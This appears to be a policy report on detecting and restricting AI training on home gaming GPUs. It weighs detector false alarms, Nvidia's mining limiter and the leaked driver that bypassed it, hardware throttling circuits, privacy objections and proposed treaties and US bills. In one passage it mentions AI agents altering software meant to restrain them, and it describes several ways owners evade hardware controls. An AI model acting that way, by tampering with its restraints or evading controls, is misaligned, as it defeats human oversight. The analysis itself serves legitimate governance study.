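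A monitor's false-alarm rate can drift even when the machine hasn't changed. On the same GPU, Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. That ninetyfold difference is harmless in an experiment, but across 100 million machines it could cause millions of extra alarms in a day.

Somebody therefore has to keep recording new games, drivers and training tools, labelling the recordings and refitting the classifier. The recording takes little computing. Rahman and Tajdari's runs averaged about five GPU-minutes each, so 3,000 new recordings would need about 250 GPU-hours. It is harder to find 3,000 different programs, run them the way people really do on a wide range of cards, and repeat the work after each major change.

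Retraining the classifier on its own alarms would save this work, but it would also reinforce its existing mistakes. At 3% precision, 97 of every 100 machines added to the training examples would have the wrong label. *Prevalence Determines Precision* points out that such errors aren't random noise, because the rule that picks out the true cases also produces the false ones.

Randomly checking unflagged machines is an impractical way to measure recall. In the example, the detector misses 1,100 training machines among the nearly 97 million it doesn't flag, so an inspector would find one for every 88,000 machines examined. To find out whether recall is slipping, the detector's maintainers would have to ask volunteers to run known training jobs, including ones that are harder to detect, such as short LoRA runs.

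They also couldn't safely set the threshold by collecting scores from ordinary homes and choosing the level that 0.1% of machines exceed. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, about 5% of the total, raised a 5% threshold so far that the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training. In the home example, 0.1% of the machines are training. If the classifier worked well, those machines would have the highest scores, and the new threshold would fall among them. Setting it safely requires a large collection of home recordings confirmed to contain no training.

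## Choosing a response: slowing, locking or reporting

When a detector raises an alarm, it can warn the owner, slow the suspicious program, lock the graphics card or send a report to somebody outside the home. A manufacturer can also skip detection and limit how fast every card it sells can run AI. With today's classifiers, most alarms would be false, so the choice depends largely on how much each response would harm someone who wasn't training anything.

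Let p be the chance that a flagged machine is doing training that some rule forbids. Let B be the harm that the response prevents when the alarm is right, and C the cost to the owner when it is wrong. Acting on the alarm does more good than harm only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

The earlier example of 100 million home computers had about 31 wrong flags for every right one, so B would have to be more than 31 times C. A warning might well pass that test, because it takes only a few seconds of the owner's time. A lock that ruins a three-day simulation would pass only if the forbidden training were very harmful. The real ratio would be worse than 31 to 1, because most people who train models at home break no rule, and acting against them is also a mistake.

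The table applies each response to an innocent owner and to the LoRA run of an hour and 47 minutes described earlier.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged owner | Effect on the LoRA run |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | A few seconds each time | None, unless the owner stops it |
| Halve the speed | A four-hour render takes eight hours | Takes 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Cut the speed by 80% | A four-hour render takes 20 hours | Takes about 9 hours |
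| Lock the card | Lost work, and no use of the card until somebody unlocks it | Stops it |
| Report the owner | Suspicion, and possibly an investigation | None at the time |
| Limit every card in advance | No false alarms, but every owner may lose some speed | Slows it by a fixed amount, if at all |

### Nvidia's limiter for Ethereum mining

The best-documented attempt to slow one kind of work on home graphics cards targeted the mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. In early 2021, people could earn money by mining it on gaming cards, and they bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, put the earnings of an RTX 3090 at about $15 a day and described professional miners buying cards by the pallet.

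Nvidia responded with the RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's drivers detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and about halved the hash rate, the number of guesses per second. The company also sold separate mining cards without display outputs. It later extended the limiter, which it called Lite Hash Rate, to other new GeForce cards.

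Smith and Cutress thought Ethereum mining was easy enough to detect. They were more worried that Nvidia's limit was in the driver, because one hacked driver would remove it from every RTX 3060. Nvidia also couldn't limit the cards it had already sold, since their owners could keep using older drivers. A limiter for training would have the same problem today, because the GeForce cards already in homes have drivers that let them train at full speed.

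To stop people from installing hacked drivers, Nvidia made the cards check each driver for Nvidia's cryptographic signature. This protection failed within weeks, in March 2021, when Nvidia mistakenly left part of the limiter out of driver 470.05, which it released to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, the driver had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for a recall to work.

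The damage was only partial because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked. One checked the width of the card's PCIe link, probably because miners often connect many cards to one computer through narrow links.

Miners had good reason to keep trying, because an RTX 3060 without the limiter could make around $5 a day and earn back its $329 launch price in about 66 days. Some miners got around the limiter by mining Ethereum and another currency at once, which used the card's full capacity. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash restored full Ethereum speed on most of the affected cards, and soon afterwards 90% of full speed on the newest ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* reports that Nvidia's next driver again cut the speed to about half, but that keen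 miners would probably keep the previous driver.

People who also play games miss out on fixes and support for new titles if they refuse driver updates. Over the years, that might have persuaded casual miners to update. It wouldn't matter to someone who keeps a second card only for training.

The contest ended when Ethereum stopped using GPUs on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. Mining speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second. The old driver had therefore cut mining speed by about 27% for a currency that wasn't the limiter's main target, though other currencies ran at full speed.

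### Why mining was easier to target than training

Everyone who mines Ethereum has to run the same algorithm, because the rest of the network rejects any other result. Miners can rewrite the rest of the program. Changing the algorithm for everyone requires splitting the currency into an old and a new version, as a reader pointed out under Smith and Cutress's article. Training has no equivalent requirement, because the owner chooses the model, optimizer, batch size and number format, and is the only one who has to accept the result.

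In the same comments, Billy Tallis, a writer for the website that published the article, compared the limiter with Intel's block on overclocking its cheaper processors. A chip can easily measure its own clock speed, but "detecting what a particular piece of software is trying to accomplish" is a different kind of problem. Tallis expected the limiter to misjudge some programs, but thought this would do little harm because few people used gaming cards for general computing. Far more people do now, because image generators and chatbots run on the same cards.

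Slowing also hurts miners much more than people who train. A miner earns money for every hour of work, so halving the speed halves the income for as long as the mining continues. A training run at half speed still finishes, but takes twice as long. The LoRA run would take 3 hours and 34 minutes under such a limit, while the LoRA-based disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested would stretch a comparable job to about seven and a half hours, so most owners would do better to accept the slowdown than to disguise the run.

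A training limiter could also interfere with its own detector. Once it slows the card, the power draw falls and each training step takes longer, so the readings may stop looking like training. If so, the limiter would stop slowing the card, the readings would look like training again, and the cycle would repeat. A designer could avoid this by including throttled runs in the data used to fit the detector, or by keeping the limit on for a set time, though the second option would prolong the slowdown after each false alarm.

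### Blocking hidden miners on home computers

Antivirus software already uses hardware readings to find unwanted work on home machines. In April 2021, Microsoft announced that its Defender security software would use Intel's Threat Detection Technology to find malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency (Microsoft, 2021). A monitoring unit in the processor counts low-level events, and mining produces a pattern in these counts because it repeats the same mathematical operations. When the counts pass a threshold, a classifier checks for that pattern. If it finds a match, Defender blocks the program and tells the user.

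Because the readings come from the processor, the malware can't avoid detection by scrambling its code or running inside a virtual machine. Defender can stop the whole virtual machine or report it. Microsoft saw no slowdown on systems already using the detector, and planned to move the classifier to the processor's built-in graphics.

Intel said that nearly a billion PCs supported the technology. Probably fewer could run the mining detector, because it was introduced with the tenth generation of Core processors, according to Intel's small print, although Microsoft's announcement lists the sixth generation and later. Even so, a hardware maker and an operating-system maker have put a workload detector on ordinary PCs. It has much of what a training detector would need, but it monitors the main processor rather than the graphics card.

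Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes how the detector handled Mehcrypt, malware that hid its mining code inside Notepad and sharply increased the processor's workload. Defender blocked it based on both the processor readings and evidence that a program had injected code into part of the operating system. Such heavy processor use is suspicious by itself in a text editor. Someone who installs a fine-tuning tool and runs it openly gives no comparable second sign, so a training detector would have to rely much more on its classifier.

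Microsoft also said that Defender was finding hidden miners on hundreds of thousands of devices a month. That total covers all of Defender's methods, so we can't tell how many miners were found through the processor readings, and neither company gave a false-alarm rate. False alarms are easier to accept in miner detection because the owner wants the miner gone, whereas a training detector would often block work the owner had started on purpose.

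Independent researchers had tested a similar method. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 kinds of event on two laptops, ten times a second. The laptops mined 11 cryptocurrencies and did 11 other jobs, including 3D rendering, video calls, a molecular simulation and the game *Team Fortress 2*. The researchers made 50 thirty-second recordings of each program. A random forest separated mining from the other jobs with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, and five-second recordings worked nearly as well.

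The classifier also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs it had never seen, again with over 99% accuracy. Gangwal and colleagues explain that different programs for the same currency have to run the same algorithm. They also expected new currencies to cause little trouble, since people won't value a currency until its algorithm is public. AI training differs in this respect, because someone with a new training method can keep it private.

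These figures are weaker evidence about false alarms, because the 550 non-mining recordings on each laptop came from only 11 programs. Each program appeared in both the fitting and the test data, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar games. A classifier fitted on one processor model was also no use on another. Gangwal and colleagues believed the method would work on GPUs but left that for future work. They included a machine-learning program among the harmless jobs, which shows how much the label "harmless" depends on the detector's purpose.

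### The reported lock on the RTX 5090D

In January 2025, Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D, a version of its fastest gaming card made for China to comply with US export rules. Before the launch, a user on the Chinese forum Chiphell claimed that the card would lock itself within seconds of detecting certain kinds of work. If the claim were true, Nvidia would already be selling a consumer card with an AI detector and an automatic lock.

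News sites repeated the claim in slightly different forms. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* said that the card locked after three seconds of AI inference or mining, and that owners couldn't overclock it, change its power limit or use it alongside other cards. It added that generative AI seemed unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with a lock on inference. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* mentioned AI tasks in general and relied on a Google translation of the post.

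Nvidia's specifications confirm a lower speed. TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025) gives the card 2,375 trillion AI operations a second, compared with 3,352 trillion for the ordinary RTX 5090, with the same number of cores and the same memory. This figure fits the export rules closely. They score a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's advertised figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of them, so the score is

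2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750.

Nasir, in *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, gives the same score and puts it 50 points below the limit. A fixed speed cap would be enough to reach that score, so Nvidia didn't need a detector to comply.

Tests of retail cards also count against the claim. In *丐版5090d小超测试,比较满意*, from February 2025, Chiphell user sq89688 (2025) overclocked a 5090D and raised its power limit to 104%, although the original post had said both were impossible. In *5090D用ollama跑deepseek r1 32b的效果*, another user, lh4357 (2025), ran a 32-billion-weight language model for 84 seconds and reported no lock. Others in that discussion wondered whether something was holding the card back, because it was hardly faster than the older RTX 4090. The Chinese site Expreview later ran AI benchmarks with Llama models on the 5090D and its successor. Khan's *China-Exclusive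 RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance* reports the results and mentions no lock.

WhatPSU's *Chinese Hardware Enthusiasts and AI Researchers Customize NVIDIA's Latest GPU* says that small AI laboratories were refitting 5090Ds with coolers suited to servers. This is weak evidence, from a minor site, that the cards did not lock during AI work, since the laboratories would otherwise have had little reason to refit them.

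None of the forum and benchmark tests involved training, so they can't rule out a lock that responds only to training. One LoRA run on a retail 5090D would show whether the card has one. Such a lock seems unlikely, though, because gamers would have complained about false locks. A detector that decided every three seconds would make 4,800 decisions in a four-hour evening. If it were wrong once in a thousand decisions, and the errors were independent, it would lock an innocent owner's card about five times a night.

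### Throttling circuits inside the chip

Hardware could also slow AI work by degrees. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) at Princeton designed circuits that would do this on command and tested them in a detailed simulation of an A100. Their main concern was an AI agent that can change the software meant to restrain it, so they put the limits in the chip, where software can't reach them.

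The circuits restrict how the GPU uses its memory:

- **Cache size.** The GPU keeps recently used data in a fast memory on the chip, the L2 cache. Cutting the space available there to an eighth slowed prompt processing by 80%, because the GPU had to keep fetching the same data from its slower main memory.
- **Cache delay.** Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed text generation by 80%, but slowed prompt processing by only 3%.
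- **Cache bandwidth.** Limiting how often the cache could send data slowed prompt processing by 66%.
- **Shared memory.** Each group of cores also has its own small memory. Restricting access to it slowed prompt processing by 63%.

Whoever controls the limits would therefore have to know which kind of AI work is running, or apply several limits at once.

The circuits are small. The cache-size limiter needs one flip-flop, a component that stores a single bit, for each combination of 16 cache sections, 8 limit settings and 40 memory banks, or 5,120 in all. The cache delay and bandwidth limiters each need a little over 10,000, and the shared-memory limiter needs none. Ma and Forzani consider this negligible for a GPU. The slowest limiter took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, which at the A100's 1,410 MHz is 57 microseconds. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which looks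 like a slip.)

This design could make some false alarms less harmful. Ma and Forzani also tested the limits on six non-AI programs for scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, which generally slowed far less than the language models did. One simulation that relied on shared memory slowed more when they restricted that memory. Switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything.

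At home, though, many false alarms would involve other AI programs. An image generator multiplies large matrices much as training does, so the limits would probably slow both by similar amounts. None of the six programs was a full game, and a game that uses DLSS might slow down more than older graphics software.

Ma and Forzani tested inference, not training. Large-batch training has a similar balance of calculation and memory use to prompt processing, so the same limits would probably work on it, but confirming this would require simulating the backward pass and the optimizer update. An 80% cut would stretch the LoRA run to about nine hours, so it could still finish overnight.

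The design also does not detect training itself. Ma and Forzani suggest relying on either a classifier on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. A classifier would bring back the problems of false alarms. A remote command would depend on a key that could be used to slow any card the command reached, so a thief or a careless official with the key could disrupt millions of computers at once.

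### Limiting every card in advance

A fixed limit avoids false alarms because it involves no detection. It also needs no readings from the owner's computer, so it reveals nothing about how people use their machines. Its drawback is that it applies to everyone who buys the card.

Nvidia took this approach with the next Chinese model, the RTX 5090D v2, which has 24 GB of memory where the 5090D has 32. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* reports that bandwidth was also cut by 25%, with four memory channels disabled. In the Expreview tests that Khan reports, the v2 was about 2% slower than the 5090D in games and up to 10% slower in AI tests, but 10.5 to 19% slower in the rendering program Blender and about 20% slower in one test of V-Ray, another renderer. The limit therefore slowed people who make animations more than it slowed people who run language models.

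It would probably do little to stop fine-tuning. The example LoRA run should fit on a card with 12 or 16 GB, so it would fit easily in 24 GB. Training on large batches also depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth, so the lower bandwidth would probably slow a chatbot more than it would slow training.

A limit on arithmetic targets training more precisely. Chen notes that Nvidia artificially holds the RTX 5090's tensor cores to half their peak speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision, a format that helps keep rounding errors small during training. The limit didn't prevent the low-cost training project described earlier, and Chen chose these cards over data-centre GPUs because they were better value for that job. Fixed limits also may not last. Older GeForce cards had a limit on their tensor cores that was removed in October 2026.

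Fixed limits make sense for export rules, which aim to restrict the total computing power a country can buy. But they are a poor way to stop particular training runs at home, because a limit strict enough to prevent a LoRA run would also prevent most other uses of the card.

### Warning the owner or reporting them

Of the responses that depend on detection, only a warning seems to do little enough harm when mistaken to be used routinely with today's error rates. In the home example, the average owner would get a false warning about once every 33 days. If the same programs always caused the errors, some owners would get a false warning every day and would soon ignore them. If the detector's purpose was to protect owners, it could let them exempt a program permanently. It could then reveal malware that was training a model on an owner's card, or an application that was doing so without the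 owner's permission. It wouldn't stop owners who meant to train, since they would exempt their own software.

Reporting lets the game or the training run continue, so a false alarm does no harm at first, but somebody later has to find out what the owner was doing. Even a correct report may not reveal anything wrong. NVIDIA publishes instructions for training language models on GeForce RTX 50 cards, so many of the people reported would be customers using the product as its maker suggests. Reports also depend on readings that the owner of a home computer can forge.

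A designer could reduce false reports by waiting for alarms on several days, or by asking the owner for an explanation before reporting. But waiting would miss a LoRA run that finishes in one evening, and an owner with something to hide could claim that the program was rendering a film.

A detector designed only to warn the computer's owner can also easily end up reporting on the owner by accident. Microsoft said that its mining detector was sending data back from users' machines, and that the company used this data to improve the classifier. A training detector would need new examples to improve its classifier, and if it collected them this way, it would be sending out records of how people use their computers.

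## Deciding whether home computers should be covered at all

The most detailed plans for controlling AI through its hardware mostly exempt home computers. Shavit excluded them in 2023 on ethical grounds, and three later proposals also exempt them, each in a different way. That exemption may get harder to defend, because a given level of AI ability takes less computing every year and people may be filling servers with gaming cards. Some critics object to any detector on a person's own computer, however accurate.

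### How existing proposals exempt homes

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, propose five safeguards for rules on computing, the first of which is to exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't meant for AI. They argue that such rules are appealing partly because regulators can separate risky computing from the rest without much intrusion. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so rules on them affect very few computers. They also want to reserve preventive controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

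They accept that this leaves a gap. Removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat took only one GPU and $200, and they conclude that rules on computing can't reliably reach hardware at that scale, so other policies would have to address the gap.

Heim and colleagues leave out home computers by regulating only companies that provide computing on a large scale, and customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They compare these providers to banks, which already check customers' identities and keep records for governments. An AI developer that owns its data centre also counts as a provider, so it couldn't escape the rules that way. A gaming PC also belongs to its user, but it is far too small to be covered.

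*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three with a chip limit. It contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China, and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The table shows the treaty's limits on training and how long it would take to reach each one on 16 H100s (the paper's estimate) and on one gaming card at the speed assumed earlier, 5 × 10^13 operations a second.

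| Operations used in training | Rule | 16 H100s | One gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 6.3 years |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years | 6.3 to 630 years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Over 2 years | Over 630 years |

The draft counts fine-tuning as training, and bans fine-tuning above 10^23 operations for models that already exist when the treaty starts. The LoRA run in the earlier example takes 3.2 × 10^17 operations, about 1/31,000 of the threshold for needing approval.

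The draft also requires any group of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility. It scores chips in the same way as the export rules described earlier. An H100 gets 15,824 points, and an RTX 5090 gets

3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704,

so it takes 38 of them to cross the line. There is a separate memory limit of 1,280 GB, which 40 of the cards would reach exactly. Scher and colleagues say that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s, or 19 RTX 5090s, but even then hardly any gamer would notice.

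They chose 16 partly because smaller groups of chips are hard to find. They expect inspectors to find 100,000 chips in one place easily, and probably 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. A detector in every home would extend the search to single chips.

Governments also have more urgent things to check than gaming PCs, such as $100 million training runs. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

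### What happens as algorithms improve

An exemption based on the size of a training run gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, the time until a task that now needs R times as much computing fits within today's budget is

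years = log R ÷ log 3.

At this rate of progress, a single RTX 5090 could do in 3.3 years what the 38 cards that cross the treaty's chip limit do now. The treaty's ban starts at about 630 times the computing a gaming card could do in a year of nonstop work, at the speed assumed earlier. That gap would close in about six years, even if the cards got no faster. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years' worth of progress at once.

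This trend is the best reason to think that home computers will eventually need to be covered. Scher and colleagues warn that "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous" if it isn't interrupted. But they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They propose restricting research into better training methods instead, so that home computers can safely stay exempt. That would be a heavy burden too, and anyone who rejects both the research restrictions and home monitoring needs another way to deal with the trend.

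Sastry and colleagues suggest that better algorithms make it cheaper to reach a given level of ability, but also help the largest developers, whose models stay ahead. If the danger depends on having the most capable model, regulators can keep watching the few companies that could build it. If it depends on reaching a fixed level of ability, the largest developers' lead doesn't help. Software attacks may belong partly to the first case, since defenders with better models could find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A model that helps design a biological weapon is closer to the second, because a better model elsewhere doesn't necessarily protect anyone from the disease.

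Even in the second case, a training detector would be a weak defence, because one person could train the dangerous model where the detector could not reach and publish the weights for everyone else to run. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. On home computers, it would mean monitoring the people who use chatbots.

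### Gaming cards in server racks

In September 2026, GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* reported that AI companies were buying the card by the pallet. The report relied on photos from a social media account, which said that many Chinese firms were collecting RTX 5090s and selling them inside AI workstations. Three days later, Amir (2026) warned in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* that the photos might be AI-generated.

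The prices are better evidence of strong demand for these cards, though they don't show who wants them. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and cost over $5,000 by September. Nvidia's professional RTX 6000 Pro cost $16,000 and had three times the memory. Three RTX 5090s would match that memory for slightly less money at $5,000 each, but for much more at $9,000 each. Amir notes that Nvidia's driver licence has prohibited this kind of use since 2017, so a licence prohibition evidently isn't enough to prevent it.

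If such servers are common, that is a good reason to cover consumer cards. Servers and home computers can use the same card, so a law that exempts the product exempts both uses. A detector built into every RTX 5090 would stay with the card wherever it was installed.

But the number of cards is a much simpler way to separate the two cases. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a business with 38 RTX 5090s in one room would exceed the limit and have to accept monitoring, while a neighbour with one card would not. The larger installation is also easier to find, because the owner has to buy the cards from a seller and together they can draw nearly 22 kilowatts, based on Nvidia's rating of 575 watts each.

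Home computers that train a model together are a harder case. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Under the last condition, a volunteer network like Agora's 330 machines could need monitoring even though each owner has only one card. The draft doesn't explain how inspectors would monitor hundreds of homes. Holding the organisers responsible would probably be more practical, since they have to recruit volunteers and give them software. That would work less well against a network that recruits in secret.

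### Checks at the shop

Scher and colleagues would leave small groups of chips unmonitored but ask governments to make reasonable efforts to track sales, so that nobody secretly builds a large cluster. Micro Center, an American retailer, already collects some of the information this would need. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* draws on the account of a Reddit user who had bought a ready-made PC containing the card. Morales (2026) reports in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* that buyers had to promise to keep the GPU in the United States.

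*离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, describes the form in more detail. Buyers give their legal name, address, phone number, email and photo identification. They also state where they will install the card, what it will be used for, and who will use it, if not the buyer. The shop refuses to sell to anyone who intends to export or resell the card. According to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026), the form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but federal law doesn't appear to require it.

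Micro Center's form is meant to stop smuggling, and it would need changes before it could reveal clusters. It doesn't record the card's serial number, so an inspector who found a rack of RTX 5090s couldn't trace them to their buyers. Somebody would also have to add up purchases across shops and track cards through second-hand sales. A determined buyer could still have 38 friends buy one card each. The question about intended use is nearly worthless as a check on training, because a buyer can write "games" and then use the card to fine-tune a model.

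The form is also intrusive, because it links a named person to an address and an expensive piece of hardware. But people fill it in only once, while a detector would take readings every second for as long as the owner keeps the card. The form also creates no false accusations of training a model. A limit on capacity backed by sales records looks better than a detector in every machine for finding large clusters of gaming cards, but it would not help a government that wants to prevent one person from fine-tuning one model at home.

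### Scanning a person's own device

The best-known argument against monitoring on people's own devices concerns files and messages. *Bugs in our Pockets*, by the security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), examines client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer searches for targeted material and reveals any matches to the authorities. Supporters say this protects privacy because little or nothing leaves the device unless there is a match. The researchers reply that it creates serious risks for everyone while offering doubtful help to the police. They argue that the scanning can fail, people can evade it, and those in control can abuse it.

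A training detector monitors activity and never opens files, so it avoids the most personal risk, which is misreading a family photo or a message to a doctor. But the general objections still apply. The detector can fail, as its false alarms on ordinary work show, and owners can easily evade it because they control the software that reports the readings.

The potential for abuse may be greater, because the same readings can be used to detect different kinds of work. Relabelling MagTracer's recordings could turn a mining detector into a detector of AI training or something else. A government that had installed a detector in every home would need only a software update to start monitoring a different kind of work, and the owner might not notice.

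Abelson and colleagues also say that people need to feel safe to use digital devices freely, and that scanning personal devices damages that sense of safety. Better accuracy wouldn't answer that objection, because someone who knows a government program is monitoring their computer may avoid legal experiments, such as training a small model for a course.

There is good reason to hold a detector to a higher standard than antivirus software, because a detector that reports a computer's owner to somebody else acts against the owner's interests. Supporters of a detector could point out that antivirus programs already inspect home computers and that few people mind, but those programs are there to protect the owner.

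### What a log without content reveals

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can identify the type of job a customer is running from non-confidential data, most of which they already have. That's a fair defence of monitoring in a data centre, where the company needs records for billing and the customer has signed a contract. It doesn't apply to home computers, where nobody keeps these records yet and the detector would create them.

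Monitoring a GPU nine times a second produces 129,600 readings over a four-hour evening. The readings contain no typed text, but they show when somebody started and stopped using the computer, and whether they used it again at three in the morning. A GPU that is busy every weekday from four o'clock suggests a child home from school, and one that is idle for two weeks suggests an empty house. If the owner runs a chatbot locally, bursts of GPU activity could show when they were asking questions, though not what they asked.

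GPU telemetry can also reveal more than the kind of work being done. In the MIT Supercloud contest, one minute of it was usually enough to identify the design of the network a GPU was training. A similar classifier might be able to recognise particular games or programs on a home card. The fact that GPU telemetry captures no content is therefore a poor argument that it is private. Sastry and colleagues point out that computers play a part in people's political, social and health activities, so any monitoring of computing could expose something sensitive.

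They also suggest that future hardware could reduce the problem by checking locally whether the rules were broken and sending a regulator only a yes or no. One such answer a day would not let anyone outside reconstruct what the owner did on the computer. This is the best privacy design for a home detector, but today's consumer cards lack the protected hardware that would make the answer trustworthy. People who are wrongly flagged would also find a bare "yes" hard to dispute, and they might have to hand over the detailed log to clear themselves, if the machine kept one.

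### Who decides what counts as training

Whoever controls the detector decides what it flags and whom it exempts, and could use that power to stop competitors from building AI. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue more generally that control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, and that central authority over it would attract powerful groups, including companies that want to use the state's power for their own ends. They cite Thierer (2023) and Howard (2023) for similar warnings. They also discuss letting several parties approve or veto large training runs, which could stop one reckless developer but could also give every party with a veto enormous power over technical progress.

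These worries are stronger for homes than for data centres. A large AI company has lawyers, licences and its own chips, and could probably get its training approved. A student or a two-person start-up with a gaming card could not easily contest a wrong decision. If the detector also slowed or locked the card, the company that maintained the detector could hold back small rivals, even unintentionally, by being slow to fix false alarms on their software.

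In response to the objection that their treaty would help authoritarian governments, Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers and monitoring training could be abused. But they think the current course is much more dangerous, because a private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave control of it to perhaps one to ten people. Their proposed safeguards are narrow powers, transparency, and control shared between countries.

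Anyone who shares their view of superintelligence may find that convincing for data centres. It's much less convincing for homes, because the companies that could concentrate power in this way don't train their models on single gaming cards. A detector on home computers would restrict the people with the least computing power without affecting those companies. Scher and colleagues' exemption fits this reasoning, although it would be harder to defend if a single card could some day train a dangerous model.

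### What the American bills would cover

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check whether they have been smuggled. The options include inspections, company statements and signals that reveal a chip's location. None of these shows what the chip is computing. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill in November 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) expected the final text in December.

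The bill has moved further away from covering home computers since its introduction. Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined the covered chips by export classes that depend on performance, so it could have included the fastest gaming cards. Another draft, from the House Rules Committee, let the Commerce Secretary narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres.

The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, goes further. Nothing in it directs the Secretary to require security mechanisms for chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres, to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, or to demand a kill switch. Either of the first two limits is enough to put a gaming PC in the United States outside the Act's requirements. But these clauses limit only what the Act requires and don't change the Secretary's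 powers under other laws.

The GAIN AI Act, another bill on chip exports, has a similar exclusion in the text published by the Senate Banking Committee, for advanced chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. This protects gamers, but it also exempts a rack of RTX 5090s, because Nvidia markets the card to gamers and creators regardless of where it is used. Scher and colleagues' limit on total capacity handles both cases better.

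The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, defines what it bans by ability rather than by hardware. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any "person or entity" and names no minimum number of chips or operations. The ban covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

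That wording doesn't exempt people who train models on home computers. Whether an ordinary LoRA run could break the law depends on how broadly a court or the new department reads "easily". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If that's right, and an openly available model has those traits, fine-tuning it at home might count as developing a banned system. According to the summary, the department would have to monitor frontier AI, but the summary doesn't mention detectors in private computers. The bill could therefore make some home training a serious crime without providing a way to detect it.
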